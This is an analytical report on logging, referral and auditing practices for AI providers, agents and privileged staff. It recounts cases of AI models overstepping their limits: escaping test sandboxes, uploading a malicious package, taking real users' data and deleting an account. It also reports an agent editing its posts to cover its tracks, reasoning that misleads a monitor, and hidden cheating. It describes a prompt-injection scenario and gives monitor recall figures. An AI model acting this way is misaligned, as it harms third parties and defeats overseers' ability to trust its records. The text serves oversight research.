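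How the company reached that decision is in dispute. Lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting. The province wants damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

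A good case record could settle much of this dispute by showing who recommended a referral, who decided against it and what reasons they gave. The people who decide on referrals should also have no responsibility for the company's public image, for the same reason that a bank shouldn't leave surveillance to its trading desk.

The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had software to detect banned users who return, but it found her second account only after the police had named her, and then passed the account to them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says a journalist later reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. When a provider bans someone for discussing violence, it can no longer monitor that person unless it recognises their next account. It should therefore search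 hardest for new accounts after its most serious bans.

#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the method and the time together. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve how it detects returning offenders, and periodically check the thresholds in its detection software. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

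The letter says some of these changes were made "several months ago", but Global News could not get OpenAI to say exactly when. The date matters because, if the company changed its criteria before the shooting, it could have applied the new criteria to its recent bans and might have referred this account in time. Any provider that lowers its referral threshold should recheck the serious cases it decided under the old one.

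*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not say which countries its violence referrals that quarter concerned, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals by Anthropic in six weeks and criticises the lack of a published threshold for making them.

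In one case that OpenAI cites, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and now wears an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI supplied only what he typed and not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, a court can't tell whether the farmer brought up an idea himself or was responding to the model. Providers that refer a conversation should include the model's replies as well as the user's messages.

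#### How readily to call the police

Before it tightened its approach, OpenAI warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). Geist argues that more transparency would be a better response to the shooting than more police reporting. Both concerns are reasonable because attacks are so rare. Suppose reviewers find 10,000 accounts alarming in a year, and ten of their owners will attack someone. If the provider reports all 10,000, the police will investigate 9,990 people who were never going to attack anyone. If it reports only the 500 most worrying accounts, and these include six of the future attackers, the police will get 494 false leads, but four attackers will go unreported.

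A STOR requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than an imminent and credible risk. The lower standard makes sense because a financial regulator can quietly compare a STOR with other trading data, and an innocent client may never know about it. A police visit, by contrast, can frighten a family or lead to an arrest. But requiring "imminent" danger works poorly for an attacker who takes months to act. In countries that have a specialist team able to make discreet checks before officers visit, a provider could refer such a case to that team.

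Canada may write some of these duties into law. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. One safety advocate said the bill's effect would depend on details not yet worked out. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill could affect.

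### Whether a warning would deter an anonymous user

The hospital's email told employees that their employer knew who they were and what they had done. A warning is much less of a deterrent to an anonymous customer, who risks losing only an account they can replace. A detailed warning may also help them avoid detection. A scammer who learns that a request for fake bank messages triggered the alert can ask for "customer service templates" next time.

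However, many people break a provider's rules because they don't know them or are curious about what the model will do. A warning might well stop them, and would be much less harsh than a ban. The hospital result is most likely to apply to people who can be identified and held responsible, such as verified customers or employees using a company account. When warning everyone else, the provider can name the rule they broke without revealing which words or patterns its software detected.

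A provider could test this with a better-designed version of the hospital's trial. It could randomly choose which minor violators receive a warning and leave serious cases out of the trial. If 20% of unwarned users would break the rules again and a warning would reduce that to 15%, the provider would need about 900 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large service could quickly find that many minor violators.

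The provider would also have to look for new accounts opened by users it has warned. Suppose that of 1,000 warned users, 100 break the rules again on the same account and 80 others do so on a new one, while 200 of 1,000 unwarned users break them again, all on their original accounts. If the provider checks only the original accounts, the warning will seem to halve repeat misuse, from 20% to 10%, when the true reduction is from 20% to 18%. If the provider fails to link some new accounts to warned users, that small improvement is also doubtful.

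## Logging AI agents and staff with privileged access

A warning makes sense only if the person who receives it chose the harmful act. A user may not have chosen a harmful act by an AI agent, because the agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account, and may choose a harmful way to fulfill a harmless request.

One instruction can lead an AI agent to take thousands of actions. In two tests Anthropic ran in 2026, agents took about 1,900 and more than 2,000 actions to carry out a single task. Agents often act under a person's login, so other systems record that person's name. An agent can also pass part of its task to another agent run by a different company. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who makes a request, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the request may all be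 separate.

### Tracing an email to the user

Suppose a restaurant complains that it received an email listing the names and allergies of a company's entire staff. Priya, the office manager, had asked her agent to book a table for 12. To trace the email, an investigator would need entries like these:

| Entry | Who acted | Action | Task came from | Information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Priya | Asks agent A to book a dinner for 12 people | – | – |
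| 502 | Agent A | Opens the staff list, using Priya's access | 501 | Company files |
| 503 | Agent A | Hires agent B to book a table and gives it the staff list | 501 | 502 |
| 504 | Agent B | Reads the restaurant's booking page | 503 | Restaurant's website |
| 505 | Agent B | Emails the restaurant and attaches the staff list | 503 | 503 and 504 |

The investigator looks up the email's identification number and finds entry 505. The "Task came from" column leads back to entry 503 and then to 501, so agent B sent the email while working on Priya's request. Priya asked only for a booking, but agent A chose to pass on the full staff list and agent B to attach it.

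The last column can show that someone else was responsible. Suppose the booking page contained hidden text telling visiting agents to attach everything they knew about the guests. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. If entry 504 links to a stored copy of the page, the investigator can find the hidden text. Without that copy, the investigator could trace the disclosure only as far as Priya, who did nothing wrong. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the chain of authority and the path of information separately, and want a system to check both whenever an agent uses a tool.

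Entry 503 should also record the permissions agent A gave agent B. For example, B may email restaurants until 6 p.m. but may not share staff data. In a well-designed system, an agent never passes on more authority than it has. To check this, an auditor can search the log for any agent that had more permissions than the agent that delegated the task to it.

If another company runs agent B, Priya's employer holds the first three entries and the other company holds the last two. Their contract should require both to record the same task number. Each agent also needs its own login, because if agent B uses Priya's, the email server will record that she sent the message herself.

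### What to record about each step

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups and ask what an investigator would need to examine each group.

| Where the cause lies | Example | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer built the agent | An OpenAI update in April 2025 made a model flatter its users | Model version, the developer's standing instructions, recent changes |
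| The task or the agent's surroundings | Testers used an email with hidden instructions to extract a user's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user's request, everything the agent read, the tools it could use |
| The agent's own error | The agent misunderstands a request | Its actions and any reasoning it wrote down |

The activity log can supply most of the information in the second and third rows, but the first row requires documents from the developer. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack an agent's written reasoning, because companies contribute voluntarily and the reasoning can be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep such details and give them to investigators on request.

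Recent work on agent logs uses three kinds of record: actions, reasoning, and data exchanged with outside systems. For the email to the restaurant, the action record would show that agent B sent it and whether the server accepted it. The reasoning might be "the restaurant needs to know about allergies". The data exchanged includes the message and the attached list. With only the action record, an investigator would know that agent B sent an email but not what it disclosed or why.

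The log should also show what the agent saw, because the software around a model often shortens long results before passing them on. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages. If the log stored only the full messages, an investigator would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored them.

### A cheap filter before an AI auditor

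An AI model can audit every action an agent takes, but this uses a lot of compute because the model has to reread much of the agent's history each time. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a system that uses less compute in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Its filter, which they call a gate, uses simple rules to choose which actions the auditor examines.

Some of the gate's rules match a single action, such as a particular kind of command. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, the system holds the action and sends the task and the agent's recent records to the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

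The researchers used the same model to revise the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds. They kept a revision only if it improved this score:

score = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (audit cost ÷ initial audit cost)

They then tested the system on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office work, 81 of which had ended in harm. The table gives computing use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

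| What the auditor examined | Recall | False positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the first version of the gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the revised gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised gate cut the cost by 69% and missed seven more harmful runs than a full audit. It also halved the false positive rate, but the difference was only four runs out of 68. On an earlier set of runs, the revised gate's false positive rate was 24.2%, so its rate on new work is uncertain.

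Even stopping 5.9% of legitimate runs would be a problem in a large company. Suppose its agents start 100,000 runs a day, 100 of them harmful. The system would stop about 73 harmful runs and about 5,900 legitimate ones. It could instead pause the agent and ask a person whether to continue, at least when the action is easy to reverse.

The recall figure also depends partly on accidental detections. Anthropic's own safeguards sometimes refused to let the auditor process a record, usually because it contained something harmful. In one case, the trigger was a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently". The researchers counted every refusal as a detection, and 14 of the revised gate's 59 detections came only from refusals. Without them, recall could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as a warning is sensible, but the log should record it separately from a verdict, because a change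 to the safeguards could make those detections disappear.

Of the ten harmful runs that only the full audit caught, five got past the gate because no rule selected the crucial action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log identified by a number instead of the words on the button, so the gate couldn't distinguish "Delete project" from "Next page". Recording the button text would add almost no overhead and help human investigators too.

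The gate did better in two simulated systems where several agents worked together. It caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs and used over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. But the attacks all aimed either to steal a secret key or to destroy a data store, and the harmless runs didn't test whether such sensitive operations would raise false alarms when there was a legitimate reason for them.

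### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of what it did. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project during a test in July 2026. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts on a public website to make them look harmless. The same behaviour would make a log unreliable if the agent could edit it.

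In Zhang and colleagues' design, the agent's software sends each event to a separate system, and the agent can't read or change the events already stored there. The researchers assumed that this protection worked and did not test it. An agent could still write misleading reasoning, so the entry for an email should come from the software that sent it, not from the agent's description.

Common agent software offers weaker separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular program that lets an agent use a person's files, email and other accounts, and three similar programs. In all four, the part that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the part that processes incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the message-processing part with a malicious message may therefore be able to bypass the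 file access controls. A log kept as an ordinary file on the same computer would be exposed too.

A company can keep the log on a separate computer that accepts new entries but no changes, and use a hash chain to reveal any later alteration. It should also compare the log with records the agent doesn't control. If the email server sent 40 messages for the agent and the log contains only 38, someone needs to identify the two missing messages.

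### The 2026 tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. In each, a Claude model was taking part in an exercise to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the connection open.

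Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted a user account.

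| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Gathering records for an outside investigation |
| Three other Claude models | The earliest in April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | An alert about unusual network traffic |

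According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of the records afterwards. When it searched the records it already had, it found the first three incidents within a day. If it had deleted records after 30 days, none from January or April would have been left to search.

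The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. It missed the January incident because the list of runs was incomplete, the same kind of gap that hid JPMorgan's orders from its surveillance software. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first stage selected the 9.2 million records (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how many others the search might have missed.

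AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In ten of its 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as inventing identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code. AISI noticed on the fourth day because its general security monitoring raised an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring of the agents themselves, and its general monitoring might have missed more ordinary traffic.

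In Anthropic's incidents, the records showed which actions the models took and in what order, but they were less useful for measuring harm. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies examining new software, but it could not confirm this from the model's own records. The company also had to contact the organisations its models had entered, and the two it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

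The stored records also served as test cases. Anthropic ran the first three incidents through the filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an internal research model whose activity looked more like an ordinary exercise.

### What written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but an investigator may not be able to tell from that text alone whether a model knowingly did wrong. In July, Anthropic concluded from Claude's written reasoning that the model had believed real systems were part of an exercise. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

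In the first of two experiments, Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly said this after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then edited the stored record and reran the model from the edited point. When the record contained stronger signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to write that its target might be real, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only when the record stated outright that the computer it was contacting was on the public internet. These reruns relied partly on simulated replies, so they don't prove what the model believed in the original incident. Reruns like these require the full text and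 the exact model version, so a log should contain both rather than a summary.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews records after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But without the reasoning, the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack, because that model's acknowledgment of the harm was in its reasoning. A company can run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything that either run flags, but this would roughly double the cost and probably increase false alarms.

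The absence of incriminating reasoning proves even less about what a model did. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating on its tasks can lead it to hide the bad behaviour. An investigator who searched only that model's reasoning might find fewer mentions of cheating and wrongly conclude that it cheated less.

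Anthropic tries not to train on written reasoning for this reason, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its runs. A developer should therefore note, for each model version, whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, so that investigators know when to be especially careful. They can still use reasoning as a lead. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. An investigator who read that passage would know to check what the model did next, and the record of its actions shows that it went ahead.

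### Staff who can bypass the safeguards

An AI company's own employees are the closest match to the hospital insider. The company knows their names and jobs, and can dismiss them. Some employees can use models before release, turn off safeguards for a test or read customers' conversations. The company also has records of why they might need this access, so it can check for a legitimate reason much as a hospital does.

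| What the employee does | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an unreleased model | Employee, model version, project | The list of staff on that project |
| Runs a model without safeguards | Which safeguards, for how long, who approved it, what the model could connect to | The approved test plan |
| Reads a customer's conversation | Employee, conversation, the search that led to it | A support ticket or an alert |
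| Changes an alert threshold or a logging setting | Old and new settings | A change request that a second person approved |

Staff sessions are also much more manageable to review than public use because there are far fewer of them. Suppose 200 employees each run a model without safeguards five times a month. Checking all 1,000 sessions against their test plans at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, roughly half of one person's working month.

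Agents complicate the logging of staff access. An engineer who normally reads ten customer conversations a week might ask an agent to find out why requests are failing, and the agent might open 3,000. A rule that compares the engineer with colleagues would raise an alert, so the log entry needs to show that an agent did the reading and for which task. It would be worse if the agent queried the database directly and the company logged only what people opened on the support screen, because the access would then go unrecorded, like the NHS analysts' queries.

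Companies have published little about how they log their staff's activity, beyond the protected log in which Anthropic records its reviewers' access to some conversations. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It said it had also extended after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents, and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In the announcement, Anthropic did not say what it records when an employee deliberately turns off a safeguard, or who outside the employee's team checks the record.

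Some outside review has begun. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, can now use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. METR is also investigating the four incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Neither arrangement is a routine check on which employees used their privileges and why. Outside researchers with an employee's access are insiders too, so the company should log their use the same way.

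The people who check the log should not depend on the work they are checking. A research manager who needs test results by Friday has a reason to overlook a missing approval. Someone should also recheck a sample of dismissed alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

An outside auditor can do much of the work without reading customers' conversations or learning about unreleased models, both of which a company may want to keep private. The auditor could choose 50 log entries at random every three months and ask for the approval behind each one. To check for missing entries, the auditor could ask an employee to open a test customer's conversation, run a model with a safeguard turned off, and change a logging setting. The auditor would then check whether all three actions appear in the log.
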